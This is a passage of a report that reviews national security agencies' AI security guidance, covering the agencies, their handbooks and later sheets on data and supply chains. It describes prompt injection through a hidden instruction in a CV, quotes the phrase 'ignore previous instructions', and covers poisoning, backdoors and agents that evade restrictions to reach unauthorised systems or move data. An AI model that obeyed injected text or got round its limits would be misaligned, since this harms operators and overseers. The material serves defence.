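# Security guidance for AI systems from national security agencies

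## Who issues security guidance for AI, and what threats is it meant to meet?

Security guidance for AI systems is advice on how to build, buy and run them so that attackers cannot steal them, corrupt them or turn them against their owners. Companies and standards bodies write some of it, and national security agencies write much of the rest: the services that intercept foreign communications for their governments, the cyber defence centres inside those services, and a few civilian partners. Since November 2023 these agencies have published about a dozen documents on AI, from a short appeal to company boards to handbooks for engineers. Following them is voluntary unless a law, contract or order requires it.

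The guidance is mainly for developers, who train or build AI systems, and operators, who deploy and run them, often after buying them from somebody else. Much of the advice depends on this difference, because an operator usually cannot see how the developer trained the model or what data went into it.

### The agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, meaning foreign communications and other electronic signals, and helps defend the US government's most sensitive computer systems. In its press releases, the NSA (2026) classes both as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes.

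Much like the NSA, its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, both break into foreign networks and advise the public on how to protect its own. The signatures under NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) include three cyber security centres that belong to signals intelligence services: Australia's is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's of the Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's of the Government Communications Security Bureau. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is likewise part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA.

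The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the exception. It is a civilian body within the US Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water, and it does not collect intelligence.

These agencies seldom publish AI guidance individually. CISA and Britain's NCSC developed the first major joint document, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023, with 21 other agencies and ministries. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, agencies from 17 countries besides the UK agreed to "endorse and co-seal" it, which means adding their own emblems. The acknowledgements in the *Guidelines* list 17 outside contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies that the advice addresses also contributed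 to it. Agreement among so many governments on one text has some value, but it doesn't amount to 18 separate assessments.

### The NSA's centre for AI security

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, as US defence and intelligence bodies were buying and building more AI (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, Fortune, 2023). The center combined the agency's existing AI security work. It was to become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

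Congress later gave the centre a footing in law. Section 6504 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reproduces, ordered the NSA's director to establish it within 90 days. The act places it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office through which the NSA works with private companies. It has two named functions:

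- to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques;
- to promote secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems (US government computers for intelligence, military or classified work) and in the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the armed forces).

A third clause lets the director add whatever other functions seem appropriate.

The definition of "counter-artificial intelligence" determines the centre's purpose. The term covers techniques for extracting information about how an AI system behaves, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or of an "adjacent system". It therefore includes attacks that use the model only to reach another target, such as an adjacent database.

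The director cannot close the centre until late December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving the reasons. The section sets no budget or staff numbers.

The centre has since changed its name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the federal government's term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By 20 October the NSA's unit was issuing press releases as the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new term applies to spam filters as well as frontier models, and does not imply that a system surpasses people. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so the centre's name in statute is still the Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

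The security centre's place in the NSA is uncertain. The act puts it within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, but Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported from anonymous sources that the agency was replacing its directorates with five centres, one of them for AI, and had not yet decided what would happen to the Collaboration Center. If the NSA dissolves that office, the security centre will have to move, and the act will be out of date unless Congress amends it.

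### Kinds of document, and who should read them

The NSA sorts its cybersecurity publications into advisories, information sheets, technical reports and operational risk notices, of which the first two matter most for AI. A cybersecurity information sheet gives general advice on a subject. A cybersecurity advisory warns of a specific threat or campaign and lists countermeasures. In July 2026, for example, the NSA and its partners issued an advisory on a Russian state-supported phishing campaign against users of the Zimbra e-mail and collaboration suite. Either type is labelled "joint" when several agencies sign it.

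The agencies don't label their documents consistently. The British centre calls one document guidelines, but on the same day the NSA announced it as a cybersecurity information sheet. CISA also uses playbooks, which set out procedures. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 describes how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems with the government and with each other.

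The guidance documents vary more in their intended readers than in their formats. The 2023 guidelines are for "providers", which covers both companies that train a model and companies that build a product on someone else's model. The NSA wrote its first information sheet on deployment, in April 2024, for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run AI designed by an outside party. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 is written for boards and executives and assumes no technical knowledge.

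Anyone else may read these documents too. The 2023 guidelines are marked TLP:CLEAR, a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to show how far information may be shared. Red limits sharing to the individual recipients, amber to their organisations and sometimes their clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear sets no limit. The NSA restricts some guidance to holders of a Common Access Card, the smart card of US military staff and contractors, but the publicly listed titles of that guidance concern subjects such as satellite terminals and cloud storage.

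The table lists the main documents up to October 2026. For documents in the NSA's listings, it uses the NSA's dates, taken from the NSA library for 2025 and a later NSA listing for most of 2026. Partners' dates sometimes differ by a day or so.

| Date | Document | Type | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Joint guidance | Security from design to maintenance |
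| Jan 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Joint guidance, led by Australia | Using AI systems securely |
| 15 Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Information sheet | Running AI that someone else built |
| Jan 2025 | *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* | Playbook (CISA) | Sharing information on AI incidents |
| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Joint information sheet | Protecting data for training and operation |
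| 3 Dec 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Joint information sheet | AI in computers that control physical equipment |
| 13 Mar 2026 | *AI ML Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* | Information sheet | Data, models and software from third parties |
| 30 Apr 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Joint information sheet | AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks |
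| 20 May 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations* | Information sheet | A common way to connect models to tools and data |
| 22 Jun 2026 | *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* | Joint statement | Attacks that use AI |
| 8 Sep 2026 | *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* | Advisory | Copying a model's abilities through its outputs |
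| 16 Oct 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Joint information sheet | Models that act outside their instructions |

Over time, the agencies have published guidance more often and on narrower subjects. Three documents from the first fifteen months dealt with AI systems in general, and by 2026 the agencies were writing about a single connection protocol.

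### What an attacker can do to a model

Security specialists have long sorted harm to information systems into three kinds, the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the agencies apply the same scheme to AI. Confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn what they shouldn't. In an AI system, the information to protect includes the training data, the operator's hidden instructions, users' conversations and, above all, the model's weights. These are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. Integrity means that the data, weights and outputs are what the developer and operator intended. An attacker who changes what a model learns or does has broken its integrity even if nothing leaks. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding the model with requests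 that are slow to process.

The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes security on its web page as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This description covers integrity and confidentiality well but does not mention availability.

Six classes of attack recur in the handbooks, and they differ mostly in how much access the attacker needs.

Evasion attacks require little because the attacker changes only the model's input, not the model itself, to cause an error. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

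Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the user feedback that a developer uses for training, so that the model learns what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who adds copies of a virus labelled as harmless to a malware detector's training data can teach it to let that virus through.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C's December 2025 post for the British NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

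Extraction attacks work by querying the model. An attacker may prompt a chatbot to output personal details memorised from its training data, or may send a model many thousands of queries and train a copy on the answers. The second method, distillation, transfers capabilities without access to the weights.

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the original model instead of an imitation. For example, an intruder could use an administrator's stolen password to copy the files that store the weights.

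In a supply chain compromise, an attacker reaches the victim through a component that the victim did not make. For example, a developer can download a free model from a public repository, and the file runs the attacker's code as it loads. The NCSC guidelines therefore tell providers to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code, and to scan and isolate them.

The classes overlap in practice. If a developer downloads a poisoned dataset, that is both poisoning and a supply chain compromise, and a successful prompt injection, which is an attack on integrity, often ends in a leak. The guidelines use "adversarial machine learning" as the umbrella term, which covers weaknesses in the hardware and workflows around a model as well as in the model itself. That breadth is why the NSA describes AI security as an extension of secure software development. The old practices still apply, but there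 is more to protect: the training data, the training frameworks, the model, its abilities and the whole pipeline that produces it.

### Why nobody can patch prompt injection

Most of these attacks have some counterpart in ordinary software, with a standard remedy. Prompt injection also resembles an ordinary software attack, but David C argues in the NCSC post that this resemblance misleads even experienced security staff.

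A similar flaw is SQL injection. Programs give commands to databases in the language SQL. A careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a surname. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database executes it, and the attacker can read or alter everything stored there. The solution is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately. The database engine never treats what arrives in the gap as a command. This removes the underlying flaw because a database handles commands and data differently.

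A language model does not separate instructions from data. For example, an application that screens CVs joins its own instructions and the applicant's text into one prompt, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then computes which token is likely to come next. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can mark where the untrusted CV begins and ends, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model more likely to treat the marked text as data, but an attacker needs to find only one wording that overcomes this tendency.

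According to the post, developers can make attacks harder by using common defences, such as marking data off from instructions and training models to give priority to genuine instructions. Filtering out known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because attackers can reword them in endless ways. The post advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

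David C would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component with authority that someone without authority can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

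This claim is based on how current models work, with no measurements behind it, and the post hedges by saying that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The claim also concerns only the model. The software around a model can still enforce a firm boundary, because it does not decide by predicting tokens. The post recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. An assistant reading mail from strangers can then use only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This limits what the assistant can do with its mail, which is presumably why many products don't work this way.

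Another worry is that language models may repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had dealt with the flaw, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application with a similarly poor understanding of the risks.

### Limiting the damage

If some attacks will succeed, the damage depends largely on what the attacker can reach afterwards. The handbooks apply three principles to this problem, all older than modern AI. These principles would apply, for example, to a company that lets a model read its incoming mail and draft replies.

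Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. For example, an email assistant might be allowed to read one mailbox and save drafts, but not to send mail, open the payroll folder or create accounts. An injected instruction to do any of those last three things would then fail.

Under zero trust, the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Each time the assistant requests a record from the customer database, the database verifies who is asking and whether the request is allowed. A hijacked assistant therefore doesn't get access merely because it runs on a company server. The NSA treats zero trust as a programme of its own and published a series of implementation guidelines for it in January 2026.

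Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that an attack does not succeed just because one layer fails. The company filters incoming text, restricts the assistant's tools, has an employee approve each reply and logs every action. The logs are useful because an attacker usually needs several tries, and the failed ones leave traces.

These protections appeal to security engineers because they still hold when the model has been fooled, though they don't make the model itself more trustworthy.

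### Attacks that use AI, and incidents without an attacker

Besides the attacks on AI systems described so far, the agencies warn about attackers who use AI against other targets. The best-known warning is the Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, signed by the heads of the five countries' cyber centres and agencies. It had six signatories because both the NSA and CISA signed for the United States. The statement followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

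The NSA text argues that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so that assumptions about risk can go out of date in months. It asks leaders to do five things:

1. reduce the number of systems exposed to attack;
2. install security updates faster;
3. deal with old systems that no longer get updates;
4. tighten control over who can access what;
5. rehearse for incidents before they happen.

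It also urges defenders to use AI themselves. The signatories admit that the five actions "are not new", and nothing in the list is specific to AI. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations in Canada. In early September the NSA issued advice on basic cyber hygiene against AI-enhanced threats (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*).

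The statement contains no figures or cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, published some in November 2026. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who, in February, used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen credentials, and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login factor. The agencies' emphasis on basic security measures fits this case fairly well. In a second case, from June, someone used AI agents in a test laboratory to try malicious code against different security products and find ways past them. Strong passwords offer little protection against that. Both accounts rest on industry reporting.

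The incident guidance of October 2026 covers a different threat, which the agencies call control incidents. In these, an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. The NSA's examples are agents that get around restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data elsewhere, or find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. An intruder might do the same things, but a control incident can happen without one. The definition of "counter-artificial intelligence" in the 2025 act is written for cases where somebody wants to subvert the system, so a model that breaks out of its own test environment is hard to fit under it. The NSA's centre presumably works on such incidents under the clause that lets the director add other functions.

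## What do the core handbooks tell developers and operators to do?

Later guidance builds on two early documents, which together are about 30 pages long. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023) cover an AI system from initial design to routine maintenance and are mainly for the companies that build it. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the deployment and operation stages for organisations that run systems built by others.

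In a hypothetical case, a company that makes parts for military aircraft buys an assistant that answers engineers' questions and links to relevant documents in its archive of drawings, test reports and contracts. A software vendor built the assistant around a language model that another firm, the model developer, trained and released for anyone to download. The parts maker will run the assistant on its own servers.

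### Who answers for security

In the simplest arrangement the agencies describe, a provider handles data, design, deployment and maintenance, and a user supplies inputs and receives outputs. They add that this is becoming uncommon because providers now build other companies' models, data and services into their own products. The vendor in the example is both a provider to the parts maker and a user of the model developer's work.

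Under the guidelines, the provider of an AI component in such chains should take responsibility for the security of users further down, because those users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. The NCSC and its partners want providers to build in protections where they can and to make the most secure setting the default. Providers should tell users what risks remain and how to use the component safely. For example, the vendor might ship the assistant with internet access switched off and warn the parts maker that text hidden in a document can mislead the model. It should also supply good audit logs at no extra charge, since the customer will need them after an incident.

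The rule depends on goodwill or a contract. The parts maker has a contract with the vendor, and the 2024 sheet advises operators to use such leverage by requiring a threat model from the system's main developer and considering security requirements when they draw up contracts. Neither step applies to a model developer that gave its weights away and may not know the vendor exists.

Eleven of the 17 outside contributors to the guidelines were companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The law firm Gowling WLG counts 19 contributors and includes Amazon, so more than one version of the list may exist. The acknowledgements don't show who wrote or changed what. These companies risked little by helping with a rule that places the burden on providers, because the guidelines are not binding. They are also not the main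 intended readers, who are more like the vendor than like OpenAI. According to Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC aimed the guidelines primarily at providers that use a hosted model or reach one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

### From design to maintenance

The guidelines contain 17 items in four stages. Most describe a company that already follows the agencies' advice ("You know where your assets reside"), so they are easier to use for self-assessment than for planning.

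In the design stage, the provider first confirms that the task needs AI. It trains its staff in the known attacks and then models the threats. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they would want, how they could get it and what would follow. For the document assistant, the vendor might list a foreign intelligence service that wants the drawings, an employee curious about other people's projects, and a subcontractor whose PDF contains hidden instructions. The agencies also ask providers to consider effects on users and the wider society, and to remember that sensitive data makes a system a more valuable target.

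The provider also decides whether to train a model, adapt an existing one or call one over an API. With an outside API, users should log in and confirm before sending anything potentially sensitive. With a downloaded model, the provider should scan the file and open it in isolation, in case it contains an attacker's code. The guidelines' notes link to a demonstration of such an attack, which uses a malicious network layer to target TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

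Other design choices involve trade-offs. A small, transparent model may be easier to debug and audit than a large one. Outputs should be useful without giving an attacker needless detail, and users should have to opt in to riskier features. If the system can change files or send its output to other systems, the provider should restrict what the system can do. The 2023 text contains little else on AI that takes actions, a subject the agencies have since covered in a separate document.

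In the development stage, providers should hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for critical systems. They should track their assets, which include models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and test results, and be able to restore each one to a known good state. Test results are included because an assessment of a model's unsafe capabilities would interest an attacker.

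The documentation should cover the sources of training data, the model's intended scope, its guardrails and likely failures, how long to keep data, and cryptographic hashes or signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, so the vendor can check that the model it downloaded is the one the developer published. A digital signature also shows who published it. Neither can detect poisoned training data, since an exact copy of a poisoned model passes both checks.

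The last development item concerns technical debt, the engineering shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI systems to have a lot of it because companies develop them quickly and the field has few established protocols.

At deployment, the provider should control access to its models, data and training pipelines, including those its researchers use. It should protect the model from direct theft of its weights with standard cyber security, and from indirect copying with controls on the interface people use to query it. As soon as training ends, it should publish hashes of the model and datasets so that customers can verify what they receive.

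The agencies treat security incidents as inevitable, so they want plans for several scenarios, offline backups of critical resources and responders who know how to deal with AI. A provider should release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The guidelines do not cover tests for safety and fairness.

Once the system is running, the provider watches for sudden and gradual changes in its behaviour. Some will be signs of an intrusion and others natural drift, as when engineers start asking about a new type of aircraft. The provider logs inputs as far as privacy law allows. It lets outside researchers look for and report vulnerabilities, and shares what it learns with others in the field. Updates install automatically by default. Because a new model, dataset or prompt can change how the system behaves, the agencies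 want providers to treat major updates like new versions and let customers try them in advance.

### Running a model that someone else made

The 2024 sheet is for customers. It applies most to organisations that run an outside developer's AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where threats are high. If the parts maker only subscribed to a chatbot on the vendor's servers, the sheet would not apply. The NSA (2024) presented it as the AI Security Center's first release.

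The work begins with the deployment environment. The agencies want the person responsible for the organisation's cyber security to be responsible for the AI system's as well. If another department, such as engineering, is installing the assistant, it should confirm with IT that the servers meet the company's standards. The parts maker then puts the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the network, behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. It also installs security updates for its graphics processors. It encrypts stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. Staff log in with a second factor that phishing cannot capture, such as a physical security key. The company also needs a way to cut off all incoming connections at once in a major incident.

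The sheet plainly tells organisations not to run a new model straight away in the main business environment. The parts maker first opens the assistant in a separate development zone, checks its hashes and signatures, and scans it for malicious code with AI-specific scanners "if and when available". Such scanners look for code in the file and would probably miss harmful behaviour trained into the weights. After any modification, such as further training on its own documents, the parts maker tests the model again for accuracy and robustness, and has testers try to mislead it. The company also stores a copy of each release in a tamper-proof place so that it can return to the last good version.

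If the assistant has an API, only authenticated users and programs should be able to reach it, over encrypted connections. The agencies also want operators to validate and clean all input data, which they say reduces the risk of prompt injection. For a search assistant, that data includes the documents it searches. The engineers' questions are probably harmless, and dangerous text is more likely to arrive in a subcontractor's PDF.

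For the weights, which they call "the essence of the AI system", the NSA and its partners go further than for anything else:

- two people should have to act together to gain access;
- the weights should sit in an isolated vault or a separate, highly restricted zone;
- interfaces should return no more data than the task requires, which makes it harder to reconstruct training data from the answers;
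- operators should, where feasible, disable hardware connections they don't need and guard against side channels, meaning leaks through such things as electromagnetic emissions.

Whether the parts maker needs all this depends on what it has done with the model. If it uses the original weights unchanged, a vault would protect very little, because anyone can download them. If it has trained the model further on its drawings, a vault is more worthwhile, because the new weights may contain fragments of those drawings.

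Access controls determine who may use or alter the system. They can be role-based, so that every engineer gets the same access, or attribute-based, so that access also depends on factors like the engineer's project and device. The agencies prefer attribute-based controls where feasible. They also recommend that administrators use multifactor login and dedicated workstations.

The sheet's advice on access, however, covers access to the model, not which documents the model may show to whom. In a search tool, an assistant that can read the whole archive may leak information by summarising a file that the engineer asking has no right to open. The 2023 guidelines cover this problem in one sentence, which says that organisations should control what data an AI system can reach and handle its output according to the sensitivity of the inputs. A summary of a restricted drawing would then carry the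 same restrictions as the drawing.

When the assistant is in use, the parts maker logs inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. It also looks for unexplained changes to the model's configuration, and for rapid or repetitive queries, which can mean that someone is extracting information one answer at a time. The logs will contain passages from the archive, so they need much the same protection as the archive. The 2023 guidelines treat logs as sensitive data.

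Outside experts should audit the system and try to break into it when it is ready to deploy. The company should repeat the full evaluation before it moves to a new version of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic updates in the 2023 guidelines, because the parts maker has no chance to test a new model if the vendor can replace the old one overnight. A reasonable solution is to install ordinary security fixes automatically but hold back changes to the model until the company has tested them, though neither document makes this distinction explicitly.

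The advice on deletion raises a similar problem. The agencies recommend backups that nobody can alter, then call for automatic, irretrievable deletion of material such as cryptographic keys and models left over from training and validation, once a process that exposed it has finished. Taken literally, the two recommendations might seem to conflict. Although the sheet does not explain how, a company can follow both by encrypting each backup under its own key and destroying the key when the time comes, which leaves the backup intact but unreadable.

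### How much of this is specific to AI

About 24 of the 2024 sheet's 39 main bullet points would still make sense for a payroll system. Someone else might classify a few differently, but the overall split is fairly clear.

| Part of the 2024 sheet | Main bullet points | Specific to AI (roughly) | Examples of AI-specific advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure the deployment environment | 16 | 2 | Two-person control over weights; checking the sources of training data |
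| Continuously protect the AI system | 16 | 9 | Adversarial testing; inspecting imported models; isolating weights |
| Secure AI operation and maintenance | 7 | 4 | Watching for data drift; evaluating a new model version |

Even this count overstates how much of the guidance is specific to AI, because many of the 15 items apply an old technique, such as isolation, access limits or logging, to a new kind of asset. Only a handful require something a conventional security team would not know how to do, such as testing whether small changes to the input cause a model to make errors. In the 2023 guidelines, only four of the 17 headings mention AI or a model.

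The agencies would probably agree, since their 2024 sheet describes AI systems as software systems. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) take the same view in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* and advise organisations to use existing processes wherever possible. An intruder who can log in as the parts maker's administrator doesn't need adversarial inputs, so the company gains little from the 15 AI items until it has done most of the other 24.

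### Is the advice too general?

Critics raised this objection within days of the 2023 guidelines' release. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, called the guidelines "still pretty vague" about practical actions. Chris Hughes of Endor Labs, who was also a fellow at CISA, thought they would help organisations that didn't know where to start, but not those that already had decent security. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security consultancy NCC Group, disagreed in the firm's *News Reaction* (2023), praising the guidelines for defining specific actions and giving examples of problems that the firm was finding in practice.

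Both sides can find support in the text. The advice to scan an imported model in isolation is specific, but the advice to apply "appropriate restrictions" to what an AI system can do leaves the reader to work out which restrictions are appropriate. The 2024 sheet is more specific but sets no deadlines or pass marks. For instance, an updated model should perform "within acceptable limits", and the operator decides what those are. Some, but well under half, of the bullet points refer readers for more detail to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices from CISA and the US standards institute NIST.

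The lack of ranking is a bigger problem for a small company. A parts maker with one security engineer cannot tell from the body of the sheet whether to start with phishing-resistant logins or electromagnetic leaks. The sheet ends with a list of eight "particularly important measures", but these repeat most of the document's advice. They include hardening the environment, checking the supply chain, validating the system, controlling access, logging, protecting the weights and keeping up with new threats.

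Later research found the same faults across AI guidance. Crichton and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list five, including a lack of detail about implementation and identical advice for every organisation. Their work builds on *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which reduced more than 7,000 recommendations from 52 documents to 258. Practitioners seem to agree. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a consultation on a later British code drew 123 responses. Four-fifths supported the government's approach, and the main request was for more guidance on how to implement it.

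In both handbooks, the agencies reply in almost the same words that not every item applies to every organisation, because attackers differ in skill and method. They say each organisation should read the advice alongside its own uses and threat profile. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* likewise encourages organisations to apply it "as applicable". This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single checklist, as the parts maker's weights show. A universal ranking would presumably put weights near the top, and the company could spend heavily to guard a file that is free to download.

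The reply is weaker on ranking because it assumes that an organisation can draw up its own threat profile. The organisations that can do this well are mostly the ones that, on Hughes's account, need the guidelines least.

Advice can be ranked and still fit different organisations. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends voluntary standards for frontier developers with three security levels, each designed to resist attackers of a certain capability, following a model from the research organisation RAND. A company would then only have to decide which attackers it expects to face, and the standard would supply the list of measures. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also call for standards with measurable baselines, after consulting more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments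 and, as the paper discloses, could profit from such standards. But their point about measurement is sound, because an auditor could check whether a company requires two people to open the weight store but not whether it has promoted "a collaborative culture", and both are among the 39 bullet points.

### What later documents have changed

Later guidance has mostly added to the two handbooks, and the additions have overtaken some of their advice.

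The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes the joint sheet on data security of May 2025 as building on the 2024 sheet and going deeper. The new sheet, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), also divides the life cycle into different stages. It begins with "Plan & Design" and assigns data risks to each stage, so a company that follows both documents has to match one set of stages to the other.

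The deletion advice cites the NCSC's 2022 machine learning principles. The NCSC updated those principles in May 2024, five weeks after the sheet came out, according to DataGuidance's *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles*. The British code then added a principle on disposing of AI systems, which the 2023 guidelines mention only briefly, under technical debt. The code also gained an implementation guide in response to the complaint about detail. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance*, from the law firm, describes 13 principles with example controls detailed enough to implement.

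The advice on prompt injection is the most outdated. In 2024 the agencies recommended cleaning the input but didn't warn that this might achieve little. David C gave that warning in a post for the NCSC in December 2025. A company that reads only the 2024 sheet could easily trust its filters too much.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) extends the older advice on incident planning to cover incidents caused by the AI system itself.

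The NCSC and CISA promised in 2023 to review the guidelines regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented them. In April 2026, the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) still listed its last update as 27 November 2023, the day it was published.

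## How should training data and the AI supply chain be protected?

The two handbooks cover training data only briefly, but two later documents go much further. The NSA and its partners, this time including the FBI, released *AI Data Security* in May 2025. The supply chain sheet of March 2026, which appears in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also covers models, software and equipment. Australia's signals directorate wrote it, although the NSA lists it among its own information sheets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the first version on 16 October 2025, and the NSA and six other agencies added their seals to the March revision.

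The data sheet is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. These organisations rarely see their suppliers' training data, so they can follow only part of the advice.

### Ten recommendations and three areas of risk

The data sheet begins with ten recommendations for anyone who holds data for an AI system:

1. Use reliable sources, and record where data came from and what happened to it.
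2. Check that data has not changed in storage or in transit.
3. Sign datasets digitally, and have whoever revises the data sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure with a zero trust design.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store it on devices that meet the US standard for cryptographic modules.
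8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing real personal details with realistic fakes.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Items 4 to 10 are ordinary data security, while the first three bear directly on poisoning.

The rest of the sheet covers three areas of risk. The first, the data supply chain, covers flaws in data that somebody else collected and tampering after it arrives. The second, maliciously modified data, includes poisoning, but the agencies also list duplicates, missing metadata and unrepresentative samples here, which are usually accidental. The third, data drift, is the growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, an upstream system might switch from miles to kilometres.

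The agencies suggest using the speed of change to tell drift from an attack, because a slow decline is probably drift and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to make the model worse. It doesn't help with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, because the model performs normally until then.

### What hashes and signatures can show

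Suppose the aircraft parts maker buys 10,000 labelled photographs of metal parts to train a model that spots cracks. A hash lets it check the delivery:

1. The supplier runs the dataset file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. The supplier publishes the string.
3. The parts maker downloads the file, runs the same function on its copy and compares the two strings.
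4. If they match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. If they differ, the parts maker discards the file.

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Comparing the dataset's hash with the original would likewise reveal that someone had changed even one label from "cracked" to "sound".

But an intruder who can replace the dataset on the supplier's website can probably replace the published hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and gives out a matching public key. The parts maker uses the public key to check that the signature fits the hash of its own copy. Without the private key, the intruder cannot produce a signature that passes this check. The parts maker still has to know that the public key belongs to the supplier, so the agencies encourage organisations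 to use trusted certificate authorities, which verify who owns a key.

For data that changes over time, NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If someone crops a photograph, the cropped version becomes a new entry with the change documented. Developers check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

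Data that was already bad when the supplier signed it passes every check, just as a poisoned model does. For example, a bribed worker might have labelled 200 cracked parts as sound. NCSC-NZ and its co-signatories acknowledge this limit in the supply chain sheet. A record of changes since the data's creation would help to trace such tampering, but they describe such methods as still in development.

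### Poisoning datasets from the web

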